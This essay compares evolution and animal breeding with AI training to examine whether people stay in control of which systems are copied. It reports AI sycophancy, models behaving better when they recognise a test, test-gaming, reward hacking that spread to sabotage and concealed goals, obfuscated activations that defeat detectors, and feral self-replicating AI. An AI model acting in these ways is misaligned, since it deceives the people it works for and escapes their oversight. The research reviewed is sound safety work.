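In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, or too eager to please. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the model uncritically praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans.

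OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version passed the company's checks. OpenAI trains its updates with several reward signals, which measure such things as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

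Automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it has since said was wrong.

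The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had used users' immediate approval both as a reward during training and as a reason for release, so the A/B test was poorly suited to catch a fault that the thumbs-up button had encouraged. In the worth-plus-appeal example, a second judge with the same tastes would add nothing. If the second judge's tastes were unrelated to the first's, averaging their scores would raise the gain in worth from 1.8 to about 2.0 and cut the gain in appeal to each judge from 1.8 to about 1.0. OpenAI's expert testers were a partly independent second judge, but the company overruled them.

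The period over which people judge responses also matters. Willison (2025), an AI blogger, quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records only someone's first reaction, but a person may enjoy a compliment in one response and still be worse off after a week of compliments.

OpenAI's account includes no figures for the ratings or the A/B test, and it does not separate the effect of the new signal from the effects of the other changes. The case is strong evidence that users' approval can favour a worse model, but it reveals little about how often this happens. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good.

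### Candidates that change under test

A candidate can also pass by having the right quality only during the test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman and many colleagues, includes a case from Charles Ofria. He worked with digital organisms, programs that copy themselves. In his system, they could copy faster if they performed certain tasks. To study how they coped with frequent mutations, he wanted to stop their copying rate from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

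Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. An organism that did not copy during the test could not copy faster than its parent, so it survived and then copied quickly in the main environment.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but copying rates still rose because some organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and it could copy faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors in the main environment.

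These organisms did not know they were being tested. The test removed those that copied themselves fast while it was running, and mutation happened to produce some fast copiers that did not show their speed in the test. This can happen in any search where the test is detectably different from ordinary use and the search rewards behavior in ordinary use that the test is meant to exclude. Ofria's second version shows that removing the detectable difference may not be enough, because an organism can also pass by chance.

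Researchers have found that current leading AI models can distinguish test conversations from ordinary ones well above chance. Developers also report that models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. In some experiments, models behaved better when they thought they were in a test, so good results on a recognisable test are weaker evidence than they seem. Such results are not necessarily misleading, because a model may recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would.

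Developers could accidentally make it harder to tell whether models recognise tests. If they preferred models that never mention being in a test, they would be selecting for silence, and some of the silent models might still recognise tests. More realistic tests would help, as would Ofria's final remedy of measuring behaviour in ordinary use, although that means putting the model into use first.

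### Three ways to judge a sorting program

Harris suggests replacing human judgement with well-defined tasks to stop a search from exploiting human weaknesses. GenProg, which uses evolution to repair faulty programs, already does this by scoring each version of a program on the number of tests it passes.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an experiment in which researchers gave GenProg a program that sometimes sorted numbers incorrectly. Their tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as being in order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a set of target files. One program deleted the files, after which it and the other candidates received perfect scores. A limit on processor time led to programs that slept forever.

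In each case, the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour. This is an advantage of objective tests, since a programmer can rewrite a faulty test but cannot remove people's liking for flattery. But someone has to notice the fault first, and a sorting program that fails only on lists nobody thought to test is much harder to spot than one that returns nothing.

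A search can cover the untested lists by requiring a formal mathematical proof that each accepted candidate meets a written specification for all possible inputs. A small program checks the proof, so the generator does not have to be reliable. Programmers already use a version of this to find fast code for cryptography. Their search tries random changes and keeps the fastest version, and a formally verified checker then confirms that this version still computes the right function.

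For the sorting program, a specification that requires only an ordered output would be no better than the tests, because a program that always returns an empty list provably meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input. Then only programs that sort will pass, but one that also deletes files could still pass unless the specification rules out side effects.

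Sorting is unusually easy to specify. Nobody has a comparable specification for good advice or for an AI system that is safe to use, and even with one, proving that a large neural network meets it would be extremely difficult. A proof guarantees only what is in the specification, so it moves the risk of error from judging candidates to writing the specification.

If people can neither test for what they want nor specify it, they can still select less strongly. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers for this purpose in a 2016 workshop paper. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

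With q = 0.1, a quantilizer discards the lower-scoring 90% of the base distribution and makes each remaining action ten times as likely. In general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times that of drawing from the base distribution. This bound holds for any measure of harm that is never negative. People do not need to know what might go wrong, as long as it rarely goes wrong under the base distribution.

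Suppose the base distribution consists of repairs that human programmers might make to the sorting program. Say 5% of them are correct and 1 in 10,000 is a cheat, such as deleting the target files. Suppose also that the cheats score highest, followed by the correct repairs.

| Fraction sampled (q) | Chance of a correct repair | Chance of a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 5% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.1% |
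| 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 0% | 100% |

The chance of a correct repair rises and then falls as selection gets stricter, similar to the curves Gao and colleagues measured. Nobody would know the best value of q in advance, but any value from 0.01 to 0.05 works well here. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, because a response is at most n times as likely to be chosen as it is to appear in a single draw.

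The protection comes from using the score less. Sampling from the top tenth applies only about 3.3 bits of selection, so people also lose some of the control an accurate score would have given them. The base distribution must also be safe, and the hidden harm must be small enough for people to tolerate 1/q times as much. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

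Quantilizers also do badly in repeated games, which seriously limits their use in evolutionary search, where each round starts from the winners of the last. If every round samples from the top tenth, ten rounds can make a line of descent up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it would be without selection. A cheat with a one-in-a-billion chance under the base distribution could then become practically certain, even though each round stays within its tenfold limit.

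## Traits and situations the judge never tested

The fifth premise of the argument for human control is that the quality people select for lasts in descendants and in new situations, and brings nothing harmful with it. This premise is often false because selecting for one trait can change others that nobody judged, and a candidate that does well in a test may behave differently outside it.

People can correct many of these failures once they know what to measure. A poultry breeder cut deaths among caged hens within a few generations, and AI researchers have used a few hundred examples to reverse some harmful side effects of training. The premise is weakest for traits nobody thought to measure and situations nobody can set up in advance.

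### Traits that change together

Heavier finches tend to have longer bills, so anyone who bred finches for weight would probably get longer bills as well. Breeders call a change of this kind, in a trait that nobody selected, a *correlated response*. An equation from the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande predicts its size:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here Δz̄ lists the change in each trait's average from one generation to the next, and β lists how strongly selection acts on each trait when the others stay constant. G is a table of inherited variation, which gives the variance of each trait and the covariance of each pair. In LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection*, the version for two traits is

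R₁ = V₁β₁ + Cβ₂

R₂ = V₂β₂ + Cβ₁

where R₁ and R₂ are the changes in the two traits, V₁ and V₂ are their variances, and C is their covariance.

Suppose two traits each have a variance of 1, their covariance is 0.5, and a breeder selects only on trait 1, with a strength of 0.4. Trait 1 then rises by 0.4, and trait 2 rises by 0.2 even though the breeder never looked at it.

The breeder can keep trait 2 constant by selecting against it with a strength of 0.2, but trait 1 then rises by only 0.3, a quarter less than it would without the correction. If the covariance were 0.9, trait 1 would rise by 81% less. The breeder also has to know that trait 2 matters and be able to measure it.

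A trait can even change in the opposite direction from the one selection directly favours, if it is genetically correlated with other traits under selection. Of 634 Galápagos finches that biologists measured in 1976, only 15% survived to 1977. Heavy birds with deep bills survived best. Among birds of the same weight and bill depth, selection may have slightly favoured shorter bills. But the next generation's bills averaged 10.95 mm long, up from 10.63 mm, because bill length was genetically correlated with both weight (0.95) and bill depth (0.90).

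Selection can also change individuals that were not themselves selected for the trait. LibreTexts describes an experiment in which Gerald Wilkinson bred stalk-eyed flies for ten generations, selecting males for a high or low ratio of eye-stalk length to body length. Males ended up with an average ratio of 1.29 in the high lines and 1.14 in the low lines. The females, which he chose at random, also diverged, to 0.90 and 0.82.

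### Chickens, hens and foxes

Broilers, which are chickens bred for meat, grew about 25 grams a day in the mid-twentieth century and about 100 grams a day fifty years later. For *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*, Knowles, Kestin and colleagues (2008) sent vets to 176 British flocks shortly before slaughter to score the walking of about 51,000 birds from 0 (normal) to 5 (unable to stand). An estimated 27.6% of birds scored 3 or worse, and 3.3% could hardly walk. Studies with painkillers suggest that birds scoring 3 or worse can be in pain. The main risk factors for poor walking were those associated with fast growth.

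This was a survey, so it cannot separate the effects of breeding from those of feed, lighting and crowding. Management clearly mattered, since birds walked better in flocks with longer periods of darkness and more space. Breed also mattered. *Welfare of broilers on farm* treats the link between breed and walking ability as undisputed, and reports fewer problems in breeds that grow by less than 50 grams a day.

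*Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, a Danish study, found no significant difference in leg disorders between types of production. But it examined only birds that had died or that farmers had killed, which are poor evidence of how well living birds walk. Breeding for growth very probably made lameness more common, although how much of the lameness it caused is uncertain.

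The companies in the British survey all had a policy of culling severely lame birds. Culling did not improve the next flock's legs, because broilers on these farms go to slaughter before they can breed. The breeding companies could select for better legs, but if poor legs and fast growth share some of the same genes, they would have to give up some growth.

Selecting an animal can also harm the animals around it. Hens that share a cage sometimes peck one another to death, so a hen's genes affect her cage mates' survival as well as her own. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, define her total breeding value as

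total value = effect on herself + (n − 1) × effect on each cage mate

where n is the number of hens in the cage. Suppose a hen's genes add ten eggs a year to her own output, but her aggression costs each of eight cage mates two eggs. A breeder who counts eggs hen by hen will choose her, even though her genes reduce the cage's output by six.

If enough of the differences between hens are of this kind, selection accuracy falls below zero, and a breeder who picks the best layers does worse than one who picks at random. Counting more carefully makes the result even worse, because the breeder is counting the wrong thing.

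Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, solved the problem by keeping or rejecting whole families, each housed in a shared cage, instead of individual hens. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

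Muir compared his hens with unselected ones, not with hens selected individually. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* reports an experiment that compared the two approaches in Japanese quail. One line was bred for the birds' direct effects on their own weight, and another for their total effect on the group. Over 23 cycles of selection, the line bred for total effect gained about half a gram per hatch, while the other gained nothing and its mortality rose.

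Breeders fixed this problem by changing what they judged, without needing better candidates. The same problem could arise if developers test AI agents one at a time and then run them in teams, since an agent could score well by taking resources the others need.

The best-known and most disputed example of correlated response began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding farm foxes for tameness alone. Within a few generations some foxes had floppy ears, curly tails and patches of white fur, which also occur in other domesticated animals. Many biologists concluded that these features come with tameness, as part of a "domestication syndrome".

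In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) traced Belyaev's foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada and argued that both the experiment's conclusions and the syndrome had been overstated. Elinor Karlsson, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story* that the supposedly new traits already existed in the population. Lyudmila Trut, who then ran the fox experiment, disputed her argument. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a published reply to the 2019 paper, accepted some points about the foxes' origins but objected that the paper's criteria for a domestication trait were too strict.

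Finding the traits in earlier foxes does not rule out a correlated response, because selection works on existing variation. But it does make chance a more plausible explanation, since an uncommon coat pattern can spread by chance in a small breeding population. The best test would be to compare how much more common the traits became in the tame line than in foxes bred the same way without selection for tameness. Until that is clear, the foxes are good evidence that people can breed for tameness but weak evidence about which other traits come with it.

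### Good guesses and accurate reports

Developers want AI systems that do a task well and report on it accurately. Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, tested whether selecting for success at a task improves the reports. They used Contexto, a game that ranks each guess by how similar its meaning is to that of a hidden target word, which has rank 1.

A language model proposed groups of words, and an evolutionary algorithm kept the five best-ranked groups as parents for the next round. The model also estimated each proposal's chance of reaching the top 100. The models tested were badly overconfident. One estimated an average chance of 47.7%, but its proposals succeeded 10.0% of the time. Another estimated 67.9% and had a success rate of 7.3%.

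Across 1,214 selection events, the selected candidates' reports were slightly less accurate than the rejected candidates' by one measure and slightly more accurate by another, but neither difference was statistically significant. Across 1,018 pairs of parents and offspring, a parent's accuracy was almost unrelated to its offspring's. In Lande's terms, the researchers found neither selection for accuracy nor inherited variation in it.

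Selection did improve the guesses. On one target, the search found the word in all five runs when it kept the best candidates, but in one of five when it kept candidates at random. People watching only the results might have assumed that the search's reports were improving too.

The experiment is a weak test of what happens when people select among different AI models. One unchanged language model wrote all the reports in each run, so accuracy had little chance to pass from parent to offspring. Offspring inherited a word category and sometimes the parent's stated reason for its guesses, but replacing that reason with unrelated text or filler made no detectable difference. Training changes the model itself, which could make its reports more or less accurate. Pan and colleagues also note that their tests could have missed small effects.

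### From the research station to the farm

Plant breeders face the problem of new situations whenever they develop a crop in one place for farmers to grow in another. *Selection on Multiple Traits*, a set of lecture notes, treats yield at a research station and yield on a poor farm as two correlated traits. Selecting at the station improves farm yields more than selecting on the farm does when

i(station) × r × h(station) > i(farm) × h(farm)

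where i is the intensity of selection, h is its accuracy in that place, and r is the genetic correlation between yields in the two places.

Suppose selection at the station has an intensity of 2 and an accuracy of 0.8, compared with 1.5 and 0.5 on the farm. If r is 0.7, selecting at the station gives farmers a larger gain than selecting on the farm, 1.12 compared with 0.75. If r is 0.4, it gives them a smaller gain, 0.64 compared with 0.75, even though measurements at the station are better. If r is negative, every improvement at the station makes the farmers worse off.

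A breeder can estimate r by growing the same plants in both places. AI developers can do something similar by testing a model on varied tasks and then watching how it behaves in use. But they cannot do this for a situation that has not yet occurred, such as a model having far more power or much less supervision than any earlier one. How much they should worry depends largely on whether training gives a model the goals they intended.

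### The argument from human evolution

A common argument for pessimism starts from a fact that Ecoffet and colleagues mention, that evolution selected only for survival and reproduction yet produced people who use birth control. People enjoy sex, care for their children and like sweet food. These traits led to more descendants in ancestral conditions, but few people want to spread their genes as widely as possible. Their desires matched evolution's objective while conditions stayed the same, but stopped matching it when people invented new options.

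Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) used this example in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* to introduce a general problem. A search can produce a mesa-optimiser, their term for a system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. That goal can differ from what training rewarded and still lead to identical behaviour in training, so the training score doesn't reveal the difference.

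Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that training hard on an exact objective does not create a system that cares about that objective, even when the objective is very simple, and he cites human evolution as evidence. If he is right, writing a better objective would not be enough, because selection can favour any desire that produces the right behaviour during training.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates a mismatch of this kind in a small AI system. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded it only for getting the coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

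In goal misgeneralisation, a system's abilities carry over to a new situation but its apparent goal does not. In the original levels, an agent that heads for the coin and one that heads for the right-hand wall get the same score, so someone choosing between them by score could do no better than chance, even after a million levels. In Lande's terms, the two traits were perfectly correlated in training but not afterwards.

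The reward was correct in every level, so the failure came from the lack of variety in the levels. Placing the coin at random in as few as 2% of training levels made the agent much less likely to miss it. This is easy to do, but someone first has to suspect that the agent may be following the wall. The agent was also a small network trained from scratch, with no prior information about what its designers wanted. A large language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want, which could make the intended goal easier to learn.

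### Objections to the evolution analogy

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejects the comparison between evolution and training. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he points out that natural selection shaped human brains only indirectly, through the genome, which sets up a brain's learning rules and sources of reward. Each person then acquires their values by learning over a lifetime. He thinks AI training is much more like that learning than like evolution.

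In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Pope also denies that modern people are ancestral brains in an unfamiliar world. People who like ice cream have usually eaten some and found it rewarding, so he concludes that their taste for it is no reason to expect an AI to develop desires unrelated to its training. He advises against rewarding an AI for bad behaviour.

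Pope's argument is a strong reply to the claim that evolution shows how trained goals generalise, but it is less successful at explaining away contraception. On his account, people learned from the rewards their brains supplied, which were an imperfect stand-in for reproduction. AI developers also reward stand-ins, such as approval, which flattering answers can win. CoinRun raises a further difficulty for the advice not to reward bad behaviour, because nobody rewarded the agent for missing a coin.

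Another proposal is that selective breeding is a better analogy for AI training than natural selection. Breeders choose the conditions their animals live in and which behaviours get an animal bred, much as developers choose training data and rewards. Breeders shaped dogs through the behaviour they rewarded, and most dogs get on well with people. Many breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked, and the exceptions are mostly breeds that people selected for aggression.

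Supporters of the proposal think AI training should work better than breeding because gradient descent adjusts every parameter, while a breeder has to wait for a useful variant to turn up. They also note that a language model can describe in detail what people want from a companion, whereas a dog's genome contains no such concept. They accept that being able to describe a goal is different from having it, and that dogs with superhuman intelligence might rebuild the world to suit themselves.

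Dogs also live in conditions much like those in which people bred them, with owners who are smarter than they are and can restrain them, so their good behaviour doesn't show how they would behave without those conditions. Breeding has also harmed some dogs, such as pugs, which people selected for flat faces and which struggle to breathe as a result.

Each analogy leads to different expectations:

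- **Natural selection:** a system that scores perfectly in training may pursue something that merely went along with the score, and the difference will appear when it gains new options. A more exact objective will not prevent this.
- **Learning over a lifetime:** a system will come to want roughly what training rewarded, so bad behaviour should usually have a bad reward behind it.
- **Selective breeding:** rewarded behaviour will appear reliably in conditions like those of training, along with changes in traits that nobody measured. People can often correct those changes by selecting on the traits directly.

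CoinRun initially fits the first of these, but the ease of the repair is closer to what a breeder would expect. Language models are a better test because they have many traits that could change together.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes without warning the user. None of the examples mentioned the model's views on people. Afterwards, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or praised tyrants. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% on a broader set. The original model almost never did.

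Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had requested it for a computer security class. The insecure code was equally bad with or without that request, so the apparent intention behind it must have made the difference. A plausible explanation is that a general tendency to harm people makes insecure code more likely, and that training on the code strengthened this tendency and its other effects.

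This looks very much like a correlated response, and later work found similar results in other models and with other kinds of bad examples. In a version published in *Nature* in January 2026, the researchers report misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. The effect also occurs with traits that aren't malicious. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use outdated names for birds. It then sometimes answered unrelated questions as though it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by calling the telegraph a recent invention.

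Researchers trained these models on examples chosen to be odd or harmful, which ordinary training is supposed to avoid. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to ordinary conditions in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They took a model already trained on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests and trained it further, by reinforcement learning, on real programming tasks from Anthropic where such cheating was possible.

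At about the point in training when the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. It cooperated with malicious requests and reasoned about hiding its goals. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. The training had rewarded none of these other behaviours. Pope's account fits the case fairly well, because a bad reward was behind the trouble, but the harm spread far beyond the cheating.

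The researchers then gave the model standard safety training on conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when working on programming tasks by itself, so it would have seemed repaired if judged by conversation alone. As with the station and the farm, the correlation between behaviour in the two settings was low. More varied safety training reduced the problem.

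Another remedy was to tell the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable for these tasks. It still learned to cheat, but its other misbehaviour fell by roughly 75% to 90%. AI developers can apparently change which traits go together by changing what an action means in context. Breeders have no equivalent method, so at least in the short run they have to accept the genetic covariances between their animals' traits.

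The study shows that real training tasks can produce these effects, but not how often ordinary training does, because Anthropic deliberately made cheating easy for the model to discover. The remedies are encouraging, but the researchers developed them after seeing the harm and had evaluations that could detect it.

### Selecting on what is inside a model

If people could see what causes a model's behaviour, they could reject a model that had learned to follow the wall instead of the coin, even if it behaved identically in every test to one that had learned to follow the coin. This would give them some control over traits that have not yet appeared in a model's behaviour.

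Researchers can already do this in a limited way. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI examined models that had become misaligned after narrow training and found a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters in the training text. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. In some cases the pattern was more active even when the usual questions drew out no misaligned answers. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour.

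This is similar to choosing macadamia seedlings by genetic prediction instead of waiting for the nuts. Both predictions depend on earlier examples in which people saw both the internal marker and the eventual trait. OpenAI's researchers knew which models were misaligned because those models had already misbehaved. A pattern found this way may miss a kind of misalignment that nobody has observed.

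*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could find a fault without knowing it in advance. The researchers trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated it. The three with access to the model's internals and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and failed. The experiment doesn't show how much access to the internals helped, since searching the training data also helped. The researchers had also given the model a hidden objective to find, whereas an investigator of a real model would not know whether there was one.

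The more often training produces bad models, the less people can rely on such inspection. Suppose a test of a model's internals catches 95% of bad models and never rejects a good one. If 10 of every 100 models are bad, only about 0.6% of those that pass will be bad. But if 99 of every 100 are bad, about 83% of those that pass will be bad, and somebody who retrains until a model passes will probably end up with a bad one.

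Including this internal test in the training objective is riskier still, because training can then lower the test's reading without removing the fault. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, showed that this is possible in principle. They searched for inputs that made a model produce harmful answers while its internal activity looked harmless, and reduced one detector's success rate from 100% to zero. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found a related effect at OpenAI. When they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

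Pan and colleagues raise the same concern about rewarding accurate self-reports, and suggest grading reports on proposals that play no part in selection. Developers could similarly keep some detectors that read a model's internals out of training and use them only for the final check. This works only if they use those detectors sparingly, because if they change the training and try again each time a detector flags a model, they are selecting for models that pass it.

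## Who decides which systems are copied

The sixth premise of the argument for human control is that only people decide what the process copies. This is true of the biomorph program and mostly true of today's AI systems, since developers decide which models to train and release, and customers decide which to use.

The people who decide which systems are copied want different things, and they often do not include those who bear the consequences. Researchers have also begun to let AI agents rewrite the rules that determine which candidates survive. The premise that people decide what is copied would fail completely if AI systems could keep copying themselves without permission, and experts disagree about how close AI systems are to doing this.

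### Competition as natural selection

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between AI developers already amounts to natural selection and will favour selfish systems. As the philosophers Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?*, he starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and their offspring inherit these differences. The conditions are not specific to living things, and Hendrycks holds that AI development meets all three, because there are many AI systems, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones.

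A trait is selfish in this sense if it helps its bearer spread at the expense of others, even if the bearer intends nothing. Organisms evolve to help others mainly when the others are relatives or return the favour. Hendrycks thinks neither kinship nor reciprocity is likely to protect people from AI systems that surpass them in every respect. He also expects AI to evolve very fast, because software generations can be so short.

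Suppose two companies sell AI sales agents that are identical except that one tells customers about a product's faults and the other conceals them. Concealment wins more sales, so businesses expand their use of the second agent, and the ratio of its copies to the first agent's grows by 20% every quarter. If the two start with equal shares, the concealing agent has about 97% of the market after five years. A person at a business approved every purchase of an agent, but none of these people needs to have preferred dishonesty. The customers preferred honesty, but they didn't choose which agent the businesses copied.

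### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They treat the conditions as only a minimum and use Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces" to describe what else matters. Godfrey-Smith places evolving populations along several scales, such as how faithfully they copy traits, how smoothly success varies with design, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Populations range from textbook cases of natural selection to marginal ones. Most computer viruses are marginal because they spread at different rates but do not mutate.

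AI development differs from textbook natural selection in that engineers often make large changes at once. Companies also borrow ideas from one another, so a feature can spread even if the system it came from fails. The most important difference for Boudry and Friederich is that people have some foresight. An engineer, unlike natural selection, can reject a variant because of what it may lead to in ten generations.

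Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication. An essay published by Human Progress defines domestication as human control over reproduction and calls animals feral once they have escaped that control. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated. Breeders can make animals compete fiercely to reproduce and still get docile ones if they reward docility. Companies, regulators and consumers mostly want obedient and helpful AI systems, so Boudry and Friederich see no reason why competition must produce the opposite.

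This is a good reply to the claim that competition always favours selfishness. It works less well for the sales agents, because the businesses that choose them profit from the concealment. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with other risky technologies, including aviation. Airlines have strong reasons to buy safe aircraft, since passengers hear about crashes and can switch airlines. Competition should favour safe AI systems where buyers would notice the harm and suffer from it, but not where the harm is hidden or falls on others.

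Boudry and Friederich also concede that if superintelligent AI systems went feral and reproduced without human supervision, selection would favour those best at staying alive and eliminating competitors, and that such systems would resist attempts to switch them off. Domestication offers some protection against this, because it can leave organisms poorly suited to life in the wild. But *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated animals and plants become feral, points out that domestication is not always a one-way process.

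### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the journal *PNAS* in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels consider systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In what they call a *breeder scenario*, people set the selection criteria and decide what is copied. In an *ecosystem scenario*, copying and selection happen in an open environment without human direction.

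Current methods that evolve prompts or models against human benchmarks belong to the breeder scenario. The standard small example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a program in which digital organisms copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without anyone scoring them. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that Tierra produced parasites, parasites of parasites, deception and arms races, although it ran in a closed environment.

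Müller and colleagues think the danger could come before AI systems match human intelligence. A press release on the paper, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but manipulates mammals. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that evolving robots with the intelligence of an animal could do serious harm, especially if they cooperated as ants and wasps do.

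The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from the borrowing of features. Boudry and Friederich argue that borrowing makes AI development less like natural selection. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and colleagues compare borrowing to bacteria acquiring resistance genes from unrelated bacteria, and suggest that a language model could predict what it needs in order to replicate and then find the code for it. Both can be right, because borrowing weakens the link between a trait's success and any one line of descent but also lets useful traits spread sooner, possibly including ways of evading control.

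Their main objection to the domestication analogy is that AI developers select for cognitive ability, which closes the gap between people and AI systems that lets people stay in control. Breeders of livestock and crops chose traits such as fur colour or milk, which did not affect whether people could control the organisms' reproduction.

The claim about breeders is too sweeping, because dog breeders have selected strongly against aggression, and Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness. People can select AI systems for docility too. But no domestic animal has come close to human intelligence, so breeders could always fall back on fences and never had to rely on docility alone.

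Boudry answers that developers have spent decades selecting chess programs for playing strength, and that the programs now far outplay any grandmaster but are no harder to control. He thinks a drive for self-preservation or dominance has to come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection, not from intelligence alone.

Chess programs are good evidence that greater ability need not bring a wish to escape. They are weaker evidence that more general systems will stay easy to contain, because a chess program can only output moves. In the terms of Lande's equation, their playing strength has almost no covariance with the ability to evade control. An agent that repairs software has to run commands, find flaws and work around obstacles, and the same skills would help it copy itself or get past a restriction. Selecting for these skills could make an agent harder to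 contain even if it had no wish to escape.

### Many breeders

In July 2026 *PNAS* published a condensed version of Boudry's criticisms together with a reply. One disputed point was whether selection by many people still counts as breeding. Müller and colleagues had objected that the domestication analogy assumes central control. When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify it cheaply, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. They think this resembles ecology more than animal husbandry.

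Boudry replies that having many selectors is different from having none. Thousands of people with different tastes bred medieval crops and dogs without a central programme. He argues that varied tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will evolve towards one dangerous type, just as dogs have evolved into many types.

Variety reduces that risk, at least for traits on which the choosers disagree. It helps less where they share a weakness, such as a liking for flattery. Variety also makes it more likely that someone will produce a dangerous line. If each of 1,000 independent developers has a 0.1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is about 63%. This hardly matters for dogs, because a dangerous line needs an owner who keeps breeding it, but it would matter a great deal for an AI system that no longer needed anyone's help to spread.

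People at different stages can also select for conflicting traits. A company may select a model for docility, and then a social media platform may select versions of it for engagement while criminals select versions that evade filters. Müller and colleagues argue that these later stages can reintroduce the selfish traits that the company removed. Boudry accepts that this could do harm but attributes it to the people involved, just as people blame tobacco companies, rather than blind evolution, for designing addictive cigarettes.

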